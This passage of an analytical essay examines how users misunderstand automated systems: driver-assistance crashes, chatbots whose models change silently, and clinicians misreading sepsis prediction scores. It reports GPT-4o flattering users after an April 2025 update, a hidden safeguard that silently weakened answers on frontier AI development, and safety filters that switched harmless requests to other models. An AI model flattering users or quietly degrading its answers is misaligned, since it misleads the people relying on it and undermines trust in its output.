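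McGee was looking at the floor, so a better message on the instrument panel would probably not have helped. A sound might have reached him. For example, the car could sound an alarm whenever it detects an obstacle that it would brake for if the driver were not pressing the accelerator.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash and ordered it to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. The jury could assign Tesla a share of the blame without deciding exactly what the driver believed about the pedal. Tesla said a pre-trial agreement would limit the total to $172 million even if its appeal failed, but Michigan Public (2025) reported that the plaintiff interpreted the agreement differently.

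Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending that summer. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict, arguing that it would force carmakers to adopt features that are not standard in the industry (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026).

### The BlueCruise crashes: confusion or overreliance?

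Two fatal crashes in early 2024 are much better documented. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free BlueCruise mode hit a stationary car on a highway at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. One person died in San Antonio on 24 February and two in Philadelphia on 3 March. The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation.

| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
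|---|---|---|
| Mode the car recorded | hands-free | hands-free |
| Mode the driver described to police | BlueCruise | "auto drive" |
| Driver's experience with the car | owner, nearly 12,000 miles | unknown |
| Speed and limit | 75 mph in a 70 zone | 72 mph in a 45 zone |
| Warnings to look at the road in the last 30 seconds | two | one |
| Likely distraction | navigation screen | phone |
| Signs of impairment | none | alcohol, about twice the legal standard |

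The San Antonio driver appears to have known which mode was active. He correctly told police at the scene that BlueCruise was on. Earlier in the trip, BlueCruise had twice changed from hands-free to hands-required mode and displayed a message to hold the wheel, which he did within two seconds both times. A driver who had lost track of the modes would probably have been slower or less consistent, although he may have simply obeyed the message without understanding the change.

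He was following directions to a charging station and not watching the road. In the last five seconds he looked at the screen for a total of 4 seconds and at the road for 1, in three glances of no more than 0.4 seconds each. The stationary Honda had been in his line of sight for about 12 seconds. A driver ahead of him had seen it in time to change lanes.

So this was not mode confusion in the strict sense, but the driver may still have had an inaccurate mental model, because Ford's manual does not mention an important limit of BlueCruise. Above 65 mph, the cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because at long range the sensors can misidentify signs and bridges as stopped cars, and braking suddenly for a bridge is also dangerous. Below 65 mph, the cruise control can respond to stationary vehicles.

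In effect, that threshold separates two modes, and the driver gets no indication of which one applies. A driver who has often felt the car slow for queues in town could reasonably expect the same at 75 mph. Emergency braking also offered little protection. Ford told investigators that it did not expect this generation of the technology to recognise a stationary car reliably at that speed at night.

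The NTSB never interviewed the San Antonio driver, but it says he understood BlueCruise's functions and limitations. Its evidence is that he had bought the car new, driven it a long way and shown knowledge of the system when talking to Ford. This evidence doesn't show that he knew about the 65 mph threshold, and he could hardly have learned about it from the manual.

The finding of overreliance holds despite this objection because the NTSB uses the word to mean using automation without monitoring it properly, or in situations it was not built for. That includes drivers who misunderstand the system as well as those who understand it and stop checking. I would call the San Antonio crash overreliance on a mode the driver had correctly identified, possibly made worse by a false belief about what that mode could do. The manual clearly stated that he had to keep his eyes on the road, and following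 that one instruction would have been enough, whatever he believed about stationary cars.

The Philadelphia driver's beliefs are harder to reconstruct. In the two minutes before the crash, the car went from standby to off, back to standby, into hands-required mode and then into hands-free mode. She described the car as being in "auto drive", which was roughly right, but the phrase is not a Ford term and might mean she thought the car needed no supervision. She estimated her speed at no more than 64 mph.

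A photograph from the car's camera shows her facing forward two seconds before impact, holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB infers from this position that she was avoiding the car's warnings, which would mean she understood at least how the monitoring worked. That is plausible, but people also hold phones there because it is comfortable. With so much alcohol involved and no interview, the evidence is not enough to distinguish what she believed from what she was able to notice. There is no clear sign that she was mistaken about which mode the car was in.

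The monitoring system may have encouraged both drivers, because a driver who hears no warning may conclude that they are watching closely enough. Ford's system warned a driver who looked away from the road for five seconds, but a glance back of 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The system therefore classed the San Antonio driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds, and he later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention. When investigators recreated the Philadelphia driver's position in another Mach-E, the system classed a person staring at a phone as looking through the windshield.

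### What regulators require

A clearer mode display would probably not have prevented either BlueCruise crash. In its six new recommendations, the NTSB did not ask Ford to change how it shows the active mode. The recommendations mainly concern monitoring the driver, limiting speed, keeping emergency braking on and recording data. The United States has no federal guidelines for building Level 2 systems.

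Rules outside the United States cover both the display and the driver's attention. UN Regulation 171, which many countries use to approve driver assistance, requires the car to show the driver whether the system is actively controlling the car or on standby. It also requires warnings that escalate if the driver stops paying attention, and an automatic response if the driver still does nothing. In China, a national standard, GB 47955-2026, will make displays of the system's state and disengagement warnings compulsory from January 2027.

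The European Union has required distraction warnings in new car models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. Ford's system would not have met the stricter test that Euro NCAP, which rates cars for safety, sets for its top ratings. To pass, a car must warn a driver who looks away for three seconds at a stretch, or for a total of ten seconds within 30, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds, so a car that met this standard should have warned him about repeatedly looking away. He had already received two warnings in that time and gone back to the screen after each, so another might not have changed much.

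Displaying the state is a useful minimum, but each manufacturer still sets its own rules for changing state. If turning the wheel pauses the steering support in one car and cancels it in another, a driver who switches from the first to the second may let go at the wrong moment, even though both cars show accurate symbols. Kim, Novakazi and colleagues propose that manufacturers make these rules consistent, which seems more promising than asking drivers to learn a new set with every car.

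Nobody knows how often silent disengagements cause crashes, partly because cars often don't record what investigators need. One of Ford's data programmes logged the mode changes before both crashes, but not whether the driver or the system had made them. The EU requires new cars to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In the United States such recording is voluntary, and the NTSB needed Ford's help to establish that BlueCruise had been on.

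## Chatbots whose underlying model changes

The system behind a chatbot can change from one day to the next, or even between messages, while the window and the name stay the same. Unlike a driver who gets into an unfamiliar car, the user may not know that anything is different. Their mental model may have been accurate before the change, but it still describes the previous system.

Suppose a lawyer has used a chatbot for months to check contracts. It almost never gets a date wrong but often misses a broken cross-reference, so she checks only the cross-references herself. Then the company updates the model, which gets better at cross-references and slightly worse at dates. She still leaves the dates to the chatbot, so she starts letting wrong ones through. Her mental model was accurate until the update, whereas the Lion Air crew's mental model of their aircraft had never included MCAS. A colleague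 who had never used the chatbot might do better, because he would check everything.

When Rushby searched for confusions in autopilots, he assumed that the machine's rules stay fixed while the pilot's beliefs drift away from them. But a company can change a chatbot's rules, so a user's beliefs about the chatbot can become wrong even if they stay the same.

### Five kinds of change

| What the company does | What changes | Example |
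|---|---|---|
| releases a new version under an old name | the model, for everyone who uses it | GPT-4o, April 2025 |
| adds a router | which model answers each message | GPT-5, August 2025 |
| adds a safety fallback | which model answers a flagged request | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 |
| adds a hidden safeguard | how the same model answers a flagged request | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 |
| changes defaults or instructions | the software around the model | Claude Code, March and April 2026 |

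On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, praising poor ideas and encouraging their anger and doubts, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company said it had started training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the signals that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but its measured results looked good. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle and had not announced it. Someone who had been getting useful criticism of their business plans from GPT-4o would therefore have had good reason to take the new version's praise as a sign that a plan was good.

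A router is software that chooses which of several models answers each message. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the router had been broken for part of the previous day and that GPT-5 had seemed "way dumber" as a result. People who tried GPT-5 that day could easily have blamed the model for a fault in the router. In December 2025 OpenAI removed automatic switching for free users, who then got the fast model unless they selected the reasoning model. Free users who had learned that hard questions went to the reasoning model automatically now had an outdated understanding of the system.

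In September 2025, people who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some replies seemed to come from a different model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that OpenAI was testing a system that switched models for individual messages on sensitive or emotional subjects, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Being able to ask helps only users who already suspect a switch. Similarly, some airline pilots look at the flight mode annunciator only after the aircraft has surprised them.

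In a fallback, a request goes to a different, usually less capable model after a safety filter flags it. The September system was a borderline case, because safety triggered the switch but the replacement could be the more capable model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in February 2026, it rerouted requests that its filters flagged as a possible cybersecurity risk to the older GPT-5.2. Some developers complained that ordinary programming had triggered the switch and that their tools hadn't clearly shown it had happened. OpenAI said it was still improving the filters and the notices.

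In all of these cases, a different model produced the answer. The model can also stay the same while its answers get worse, which is harder to spot because the name on the screen is still correct.

### Claude Code: three changes around the model

In March and April 2026, developers complained that Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes, none of which altered the Claude models.

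| In effect | Change | What users noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | default "effort" lowered from high to medium, so the model thought for less time | less intelligent answers |
| 26 March to 10 April | a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once been idle for over an hour | forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool |
| 16 to 20 April | an added instruction to keep replies short | worse code |

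The changes overlapped for part of this time, and for several days in mid-April none of them was active. The second change did not affect developers who never left a session idle for an hour. Only the third affected the newest model, Opus 4.7. Two colleagues could therefore have disagreed about whether Claude Code had got worse and both been right about their own sessions.

The bug probably also made some users reach their usage limits sooner than they expected. Anthropic believes this happened because the system, having discarded the old reasoning, could not reuse stored copies of earlier text. To work out what had happened, a user would have had to connect the forgetfulness with the seemingly unrelated problem of usage limits, and also separate it from two other causes of poor answers.

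Anthropic also struggled to diagnose the problems, though it had far more information than any user. It began investigating in early March but at first could not distinguish the reports from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the tool reproduced the problems. Many staff were using a different build from the public one. The bug had passed several human and automated reviews, and two unrelated experiments partly hid it. Finding its cause took more than a week. The instruction to keep replies short had shown no problems in weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only when it ran a broader set and removed the instructions line by line.

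Anthropic explained the first change, a lower default effort level, in a message inside Claude Code, and later added startup notices and a visible effort selector. Most users still stayed on medium effort. Some may have preferred the faster answers, while others probably clicked past the message and later wondered why the tool seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the higher default after users said they would rather choose lower effort themselves for simple tasks.

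### Why users blame the wrong thing

A few bad answers are weak evidence that a chatbot has changed, because an unchanged chatbot can answer the same question well one day and badly the next. Suppose a coding assistant solves 80% of a developer's tasks, and an update lowers this to 70%. Over ten tasks, the old version has about a one-in-three chance of solving seven or fewer, and the new one has nearly a two-in-five chance of solving eight or more. Many users will therefore miss the decline, while many whose version hasn't changed will be sure that something is wrong. Smaller drops are almost impossible for one person to detect. By the usual statistical standards, telling a success rate of 77% from one of 80% takes about 3,000 tasks on each version.

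A user who gets a run of bad answers can suspect their prompts, the difficulty of the task, bad luck, a fault or a deliberate downgrade. It is tempting to blame the prompt because it is the one thing the user can change. A developer affected by the Claude Code bug might have rewritten their instructions, tested them in a new session and found that the forgetfulness had gone. The new session would have fixed the problem, since the bug affected only sessions that had been idle, but the developer would have credited the new wording and perhaps kept it for months.

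Users can also make the opposite mistake and assume that every bad week is a deliberate downgrade. In its April account, Anthropic wrote that "we never intentionally degrade our models", and the three causes it found look like misjudgements and a bug rather than a hidden policy. Less than seven weeks later, it released a model with a safeguard designed to make some answers less useful without telling the user. A user who wrongly suspected a deliberate downgrade in April could have been right to suspect one in June, and couldn't have told the difference from the chat window.

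Even a careful comparison of two versions of a model can misidentify what changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, initially reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March 2023 to 2.4% in June. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out that every number in the test was prime. The March version nearly always classified numbers as prime, and the June version nearly always classified them as not prime. The update had changed the model's usual answer, but the test gave no evidence that either version could tell primes from other numbers. The change would still have affected anyone who relied on the answers.

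### What Claude Fable 5 hid

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, on 9 June 2026. Separate AI systems called classifiers checked requests for misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. The same happened with suspected distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing one.

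A fourth safeguard covered "frontier LLM development", meaning work on the most advanced language models, such as building training infrastructure or designing chips for them. Anthropic described the safeguard on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, a document of safety information and test results, but left it out of the launch announcement.

Press accounts disagree about what this safeguard did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, describes a silent switch to a less capable model, while WinBuzzer reports that the hidden measure targeted suspected distillation. The original system card passage, reprinted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) and quoted at length by Willison (2026), contradicts both accounts. It says that for frontier LLM development, Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively and with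 no sign to the user, instead of falling back to a different model. It lists distillation among the visible safeguards.

According to the passage, the system could change the text of the request before the model received it, push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it was working ("steering vectors"), or alter its behaviour with a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected little effect on anything except the model's usefulness for developing frontier models.

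Anthropic rewrote that passage on 11 June to describe a visible fallback. Readers of the current system card will not find the original wording, which may have added to the confusion. However, a later section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) still says that the first version involved "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities", which fits the original wording and not a switch of models. The same section says that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. Anthropic replaced the prototypes before launch, but their failures show that a measure meant to weaken a model on one subject can disrupt its reasoning more generally.

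The figures that appear in reports of the case measure different things:

- Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3 requests in 10,000, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.
- It also said that more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback. This figure concerns the visible switches, and it counts whole sessions instead of requests.

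If Anthropic's estimate was right, the hidden safeguard affected far fewer requests than the visible ones. Anthropic made that estimate in advance and did not publish a count of the requests actually affected in the day and a half before it changed course.

The safeguard could have altered much more than 0.03% of the requests from the organisations concerned. If nearly all of the affected requests came from 0.1% of organisations, and those organisations each sent the average number of requests, the safeguard would have altered about 30% of their requests. They probably sent many more than average, which would make the share lower, perhaps much lower.

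Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that both Anthropic's regular critics and AI safety researchers who usually side with the company objected to the limits. Late on 10 June, Anthropic apologised and announced that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. It explained that visible safeguards take time to build because people can probe them, so they have to be robust. It said it could target invisible safeguards more narrowly and release them sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). Anthropic called its choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that the visible ones would produce more false positives while it improved the classifiers.

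### How Claude shows a switch now

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that when a classifier flags a request to Fable 5 or its successor, Fable 5.1, an Opus model answers it in the same conversation. The user sees a notice that the model has switched and a label on the answer naming the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the same display for two newer Opus models, which have their own fallbacks.

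| Subject of the flagged request | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
| biology with possible harmful uses | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | no fallback |
| frontier LLM development | an Opus model answers | Opus 5 answers | no fallback |
| extracting the model's reasoning | an Opus model answers | blocked | blocked |

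The label stays on the answer, so a Claude user can scroll back and find the message where the model changed. The green box on a Boeing flight mode annunciator, by contrast, appears only briefly.

A user can still lose track of which model is answering. After a fallback, the model selector stays on Opus for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, so one flagged message causes an indirect mode change that affects all later messages. Someone who misses the notice early in a long session could use a different model for hours without realizing it. The cause of a switch can also be hard to identify, because the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. A harmless question about a long document can trigger a switch because of a paragraph the user has never read.

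Users can turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, which is slower but impossible to overlook, and the user decides whether to rewrite the message or send it to another model.

For developers who build their own products on Claude, a refused request comes back marked as a successful response, with a separate field that gives the refusal as the reason for stopping, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. A program that checks only for error codes would miss the refusal. Developers can set up a fallback to another model, and the response then records the switch, but users learn of it only if the developer chooses to show it. A clinic's chatbot built this way could change models mid-conversation without notifying the nurse using it.

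The filters change as well. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after launch triggered a downgrade, but that the same question produced a normal answer by the time the article came out. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update in August that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. A user who had learned in June to take every medical question elsewhere would have benefited only if they heard about the update.

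### When a better model makes the user worse

The lawyer with the contracts got worse results from a model that may well have been better overall. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) showed experimentally that this can happen. Participants played a game in which they decided whether objects on a production line were defective. They could accept an AI system's recommendation or do the work themselves. Doing the work took time, but a wrong decision brought a larger penalty. The AI system made its mistakes on particular kinds of object, so players could learn when not to trust it.

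Partway through the experiment, the researchers replaced the AI system with a more accurate one. When the new system made no mistakes that the old one had avoided, the teams did better. When it had the same gain in accuracy but made some mistakes that the old one had avoided, the teams did worse than before the update.

Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose the old system is right in 80 cases out of 100, and the user has learned to check exactly the 20 that it gets wrong. If the user's own checks are always right, the team gets all 100. Now compare two updates that both raise the system's accuracy to 85:

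| | Update A | Update B |
|---|---|---|
| Old errors fixed | 5 | 15 |
| New errors | 0 | 10 |
| Cases the new system gets right | 85 | 85 |
| Cases the team gets right if the user's habits don't change | 100 | 90 |

With update B, the user keeps checking the same 20 cases, though most no longer need it, and accepts 10 wrong answers in cases that used to be safe. A company that looks only at accuracy cannot tell the two updates apart.

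Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring the difference with a compatibility score:

compatibility = (cases that both versions get right) / (cases that the old version got right)

Update A scores 80/80, or 100%, and Update B scores 70/80, or 87.5%. The researchers then retrained prediction models on more data for three practical problems, including predicting deaths in hospital, and found that the retrained versions often made errors on cases that the earlier ones had got right. Penalizing new errors during training improved compatibility, often with little loss of accuracy.

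*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) later reported the same pattern in language models. Even when a newer model scored better overall, it got some cases wrong that its predecessor had got right. The paper's training method reduced these "negative flips" by up to 40%. The study measured only models, so the evidence that new errors hurt users still rests largely on the production-line game.

Chatbot users differ from those players in ways that could make a model change either less or more harmful. The game made the AI system's weak spots easy to learn, whereas few people know a chatbot's weak spots so exactly, and someone with only a vague idea of them has less to lose when the model changes. But players soon found out when they had accepted a bad recommendation. A lawyer may not discover the wrong date until a client misses a deadline, and until then she has no reason to change how she works.

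### Whether to tell users

Companies have reasons for not announcing every change. Most people don't want to choose from a list of models before asking a simple question. Altman reported that the GPT-5 router raised the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day from under 1% to 7%, so many people who would never have selected one benefited from it. Routing also saves money, because reasoning models cost more to run and simple questions don't need them.

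These are good arguments for letting software choose the model, but they hardly support hiding the choice. Users who don't care can ignore a small label under the answer naming the model. The commercial drawback is that customers may resent learning that the cheaper model answered.

Safeguards are the harder case because people with bad intentions can learn from a visible notice which requests the filter catches. A company may respond by broadening the filter, which then stops more innocent people. Anthropic expected this when it made the Fable 5 safeguard visible. Secrecy therefore has the real benefit of interrupting fewer conversations, at least for users whom the filter classifies correctly.

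But *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises a question. If hidden safeguards are more robust, why did Anthropic not use them against cyberattacks and biological weapons, where a failure would presumably be worse? Anthropic's explanation suggests that secrecy mainly saved time, because a hidden safeguard did not need to be as robust before launch. That justifies a temporary measure at most. Anthropic also told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to catch up with the United States in chips. That is a reason to restrict such requests, but it does not explain why the restriction should be hidden from researchers who trigger it by mistake.

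The case for telling users about a model switch is strongest when someone is testing the model. According to the system card, Fable 5 scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming. The same model without the safeguards, which Anthropic sells to selected partners as Mythos 5, scored 88.0%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safety filter intervened and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Because the switches were visible, Anthropic could report them, and readers can see that the lower score partly reflects Opus 4.8's work. With a hidden safeguard, an outside tester would have attributed the whole score to Fable 5 and misjudged what the model could do.

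Users also need to know which system answered before they can decide how far to rely on it, and they can't reliably infer this from the quality of the answer. One commenter on the essay was checking the mathematics in a machine learning paper when the chatbot visibly switched to Opus 4.8. The work was good, and the commenter said they would not have known about the switch without the notice. Opus 4.8 is the weaker model, so on a harder problem, a user who saw no notice might have taken its failure as proof that Fable 5 could not solve the problem either.

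Visible safeguards are also easier to correct, because users can't report a false positive they don't know about. Users of the visible filters reported harmless requests that the filters had caught, and Anthropic asks for such reports to help it narrow the filters. The essay adds that a hidden safeguard could gradually cover more subjects while people outside the company saw only a model that seemed to be getting worse.

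A hidden safeguard also makes people doubt the model in far more cases than the safeguard affects. AI safety researchers told the essay's writer that they could not tell whether their projects would trigger the one in Fable 5, and they hesitated to use the model at all. The safeguard was meant for 0.03% of traffic, but it gave everyone working near that subject a reason to distrust bad answers and perhaps good ones too.

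A company could compromise by announcing that a safeguard exists without saying when it acts, roughly as the first system card did. That is probably enough for someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals, but it is not enough for a tester or an engineer debugging a program, who need to know whether the safeguard affected a particular answer. A company that fears probing could instead report flagged requests later, for example as a weekly count for each account. Attackers would get much slower feedback, and honest users could still discover that something other than their prompts had caused a week of puzzling answers.

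## What clinicians take a prediction score to mean

A chatbot user may not know which model wrote an answer. A clinician may know exactly which prediction tool produced a score and still be wrong about what the score means. Suppose hospital software gives a patient a score of 30 out of 100 for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. A doctor might conclude that the patient has a 30% chance of having sepsis now and should get antibiotics. That conclusion can contain four separate misreadings:

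| Misreading | What the clinician concludes | What the output may mean |
|---|---|---|
| a ranking taken for a probability | the chance of sepsis is 30% | this patient is at higher risk than one who scores 20 |
| a forecast taken for a diagnosis | the patient has sepsis now | the patient may develop sepsis in the next few hours |
| the prediction target taken for the condition | the score is about sepsis as doctors understand it | the score is about whatever the developers counted as sepsis, such as a bill for treating it |
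| an alert taken for a recommendation to treat | the patient should get antibiotics | the score has passed a threshold that the hospital chose |

The prediction target is the event, as defined in the training data, whose likelihood the model estimates.

Whether a clinician understands a prediction score is a separate question from whether the score is accurate. A clinician who understands a score may still disagree with it, which to an observer looks much like misunderstanding.

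### What an alert was worth

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the medical-records company Epic Systems. The model calculated a score from 0 to 100 from each patient's record several times an hour. At the University of Michigan's hospital, a score of 6 or more triggered an alert (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*). Epic had suggested a threshold between 5 and 8.

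*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan. About 7% of them involved sepsis. The model flagged 33% of the stays with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83% of the others unflagged (its specificity). For 1,000 stays, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
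| Alert | 23 | 158 | 181 |
| No alert | 47 | 772 | 819 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

Only 23 of the 181 alerts, about one in eight, were correct. Most patients don't have sepsis, so even a modest rate of false alarms among them produces far more false alerts than correct ones. A patient's chance of sepsis rose from 7% to about 13% with an alert and fell only to about 6% without one, so the absence of an alert gave doctors almost no reason to be reassured.

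These figures count each patient once and cover the rest of the hospital stay. The chance of sepsis within a few hours is much smaller. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that clinicians who re-examined patients every time the score passed 6 would have to evaluate 109 patients to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

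Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a threshold that flagged many patients. In a statement quoted in TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, it also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. That would be a real benefit, but only for about one in every 38 patients flagged.

### What the model counted as sepsis

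Epic had trained the model on hospital stays billed as sepsis and set the start of each case at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab tests. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains that the model therefore predicted the sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, but that clinicians miss some cases. Singh thought a different definition of sepsis would be more useful, but did not think Epic's analysis was wrong.

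A doctor could easily take a high score as an independent second opinion when the doctor's own orders had partly influenced it. Kamran and colleagues tested for this influence in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They measured accuracy by the AUROC, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, which is 0.5 if scores are assigned at random.

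| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| all, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| only those before clinicians ordered any test or treatment that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, 5% of patients flagged before clinicians began to act had sepsis, about the same as among patients picked at random, so the alerts were of little use at that stage.

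The model's reliance on clinicians' orders explains at most part of the fall in accuracy. Hospitals also have less data about a patient early on, and the accuracy of a simple comparison model that used no orders fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Jenna Wiens, the study's senior researcher, stated the conclusion cautiously in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), saying the team "suspect" that some of the data encode clinicians' suspicions.

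Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it in four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when scores produced after clinicians had recognised sepsis were excluded. The new version therefore gives doctors information they don't already have. In August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations were using it, but more than 100 still had the original.

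The new version's target still depends partly on what clinicians do. It uses a research definition called Sepsis-3, which in practice counts a patient as a case only if someone has ordered both antibiotics and a culture of blood or another body fluid, so it excludes patients whose sepsis nobody suspected.

Clinicians can also misunderstand the timing of the event a model predicts. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) gave 153 clinicians descriptions of real sepsis cases and asked when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the onset of sepsis as defined by Sepsis-3. By these clinicians' standards, a doctor who takes the predicted onset as the time to begin treatment would begin far too late. The study did not measure how many doctors are unaware of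 this gap.

### What a score of 12 means

Hospitals and researchers have described Epic's sepsis score inconsistently. Aquino (2019) reports that staff at Saint Louis University Hospital treated the original score as a percentage, with alerts at 6% in the emergency department and 8% on the wards. Epic said in a 2021 statement that the model indicated "the probability of a likelihood of sepsis", which leaves unclear whether the score is itself a probability. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) say in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* that the second version's score is not an absolute probability.

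Wong and colleagues found that the University of Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to flag 60% of sepsis cases, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. If the score were a true probability, at least 37% of the patients who reached 37 at Emory should have developed sepsis, but only 25% did. A doctor who moved from one hospital to the other would have to relearn what the scores mean.

Cardiologists in Kyoto had similar trouble with an app that scored the risk of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, returning after a procedure to stop it. In *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients* (She, Siriaraya and colleagues, 2025), seven of them tried it on real patients' data. One said there were a lot of questions about "what 12 means". An interviewer explained that in practice scores ran from about 3 or 4 to somewhere between 80 and 92, so 12 was near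 the bottom. If 12 were read as a percentage, though, it would be close to average for the patients whose data trained the model, since 13% of them developed atrial fibrillation over about six years.

Those patients had also developed it for the first time, but the app presented the score as the risk of recurrence. Cardiologists could not have discovered this mismatch from the number on the screen.

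Asking what a score of 12 means is reasonable, and shows uncertainty rather than misunderstanding. The cardiologists more clearly misunderstood the app's explanations, which listed the features of the patient's heart trace that had contributed to the score. They thought they could lower the risk by treating these features, but the features helped predict the condition and did not necessarily cause it.

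Another solution, which one of the cardiologists wanted, is to replace the number with a few risk levels. Clinicians then have to know the cut-offs to interpret a level. Gray, Page and colleagues, in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed papers on 130 tools and found 51 that sorted patients into risk levels. Only 35 papers explained how their tool classified patients, and 17 of those used arbitrary cut-offs. One tool labelled patients "low risk" at any probability below 50%.

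Different staff may also need different outputs. Blythe, Naicker and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, interviewed eight nurses and seven doctors at two Brisbane hospitals about Q-ADDS, which turns vital signs into a score for the risk that a patient's condition will worsen. The doctors found the scores arbitrary and would have preferred the probability of a specific event, while the nurses cared more about being told how to respond to each score. These preferences suggest that a probability alone would not suit everyone, but they don't show that either group misread the scores.

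### Patients who do not look ill yet

The best evidence of clinicians mistaking a forecast for a diagnosis comes from Sepsis Watch, a tool at Duke University Hospital. Every hour, it estimates the chance that each emergency patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within four hours. A black card marks patients who already meet the definition, and a red card marks those at high risk. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the cards and phones the emergency doctor.

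Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight nurses and seven emergency doctors for *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. One nurse said that doctors would not treat patients who looked stable, and that the biggest thing people didn't get was that "we're trying to catch it before it's unstable". Another said doctors asked why a patient was high-risk when "they don't look septic here".

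A patient's healthy appearance now is weak evidence against a forecast for the next four hours, so some of these doctors may have misread the red card. However, the accounts come from nurses, and a doctor could know that the card was a forecast and still doubt it. The doctors had reasons for doubt. One had sent at least two patients to intensive care without getting a call about them, and had received false alarms for patients with lung disease.

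Another doctor had noticed that ordering blood cultures reliably led to a call about an hour later. This looks like an accurate mental model. Kamran and colleagues later found something similar in the original Epic model, whose accuracy fell most when they excluded scores recorded after a blood culture order.

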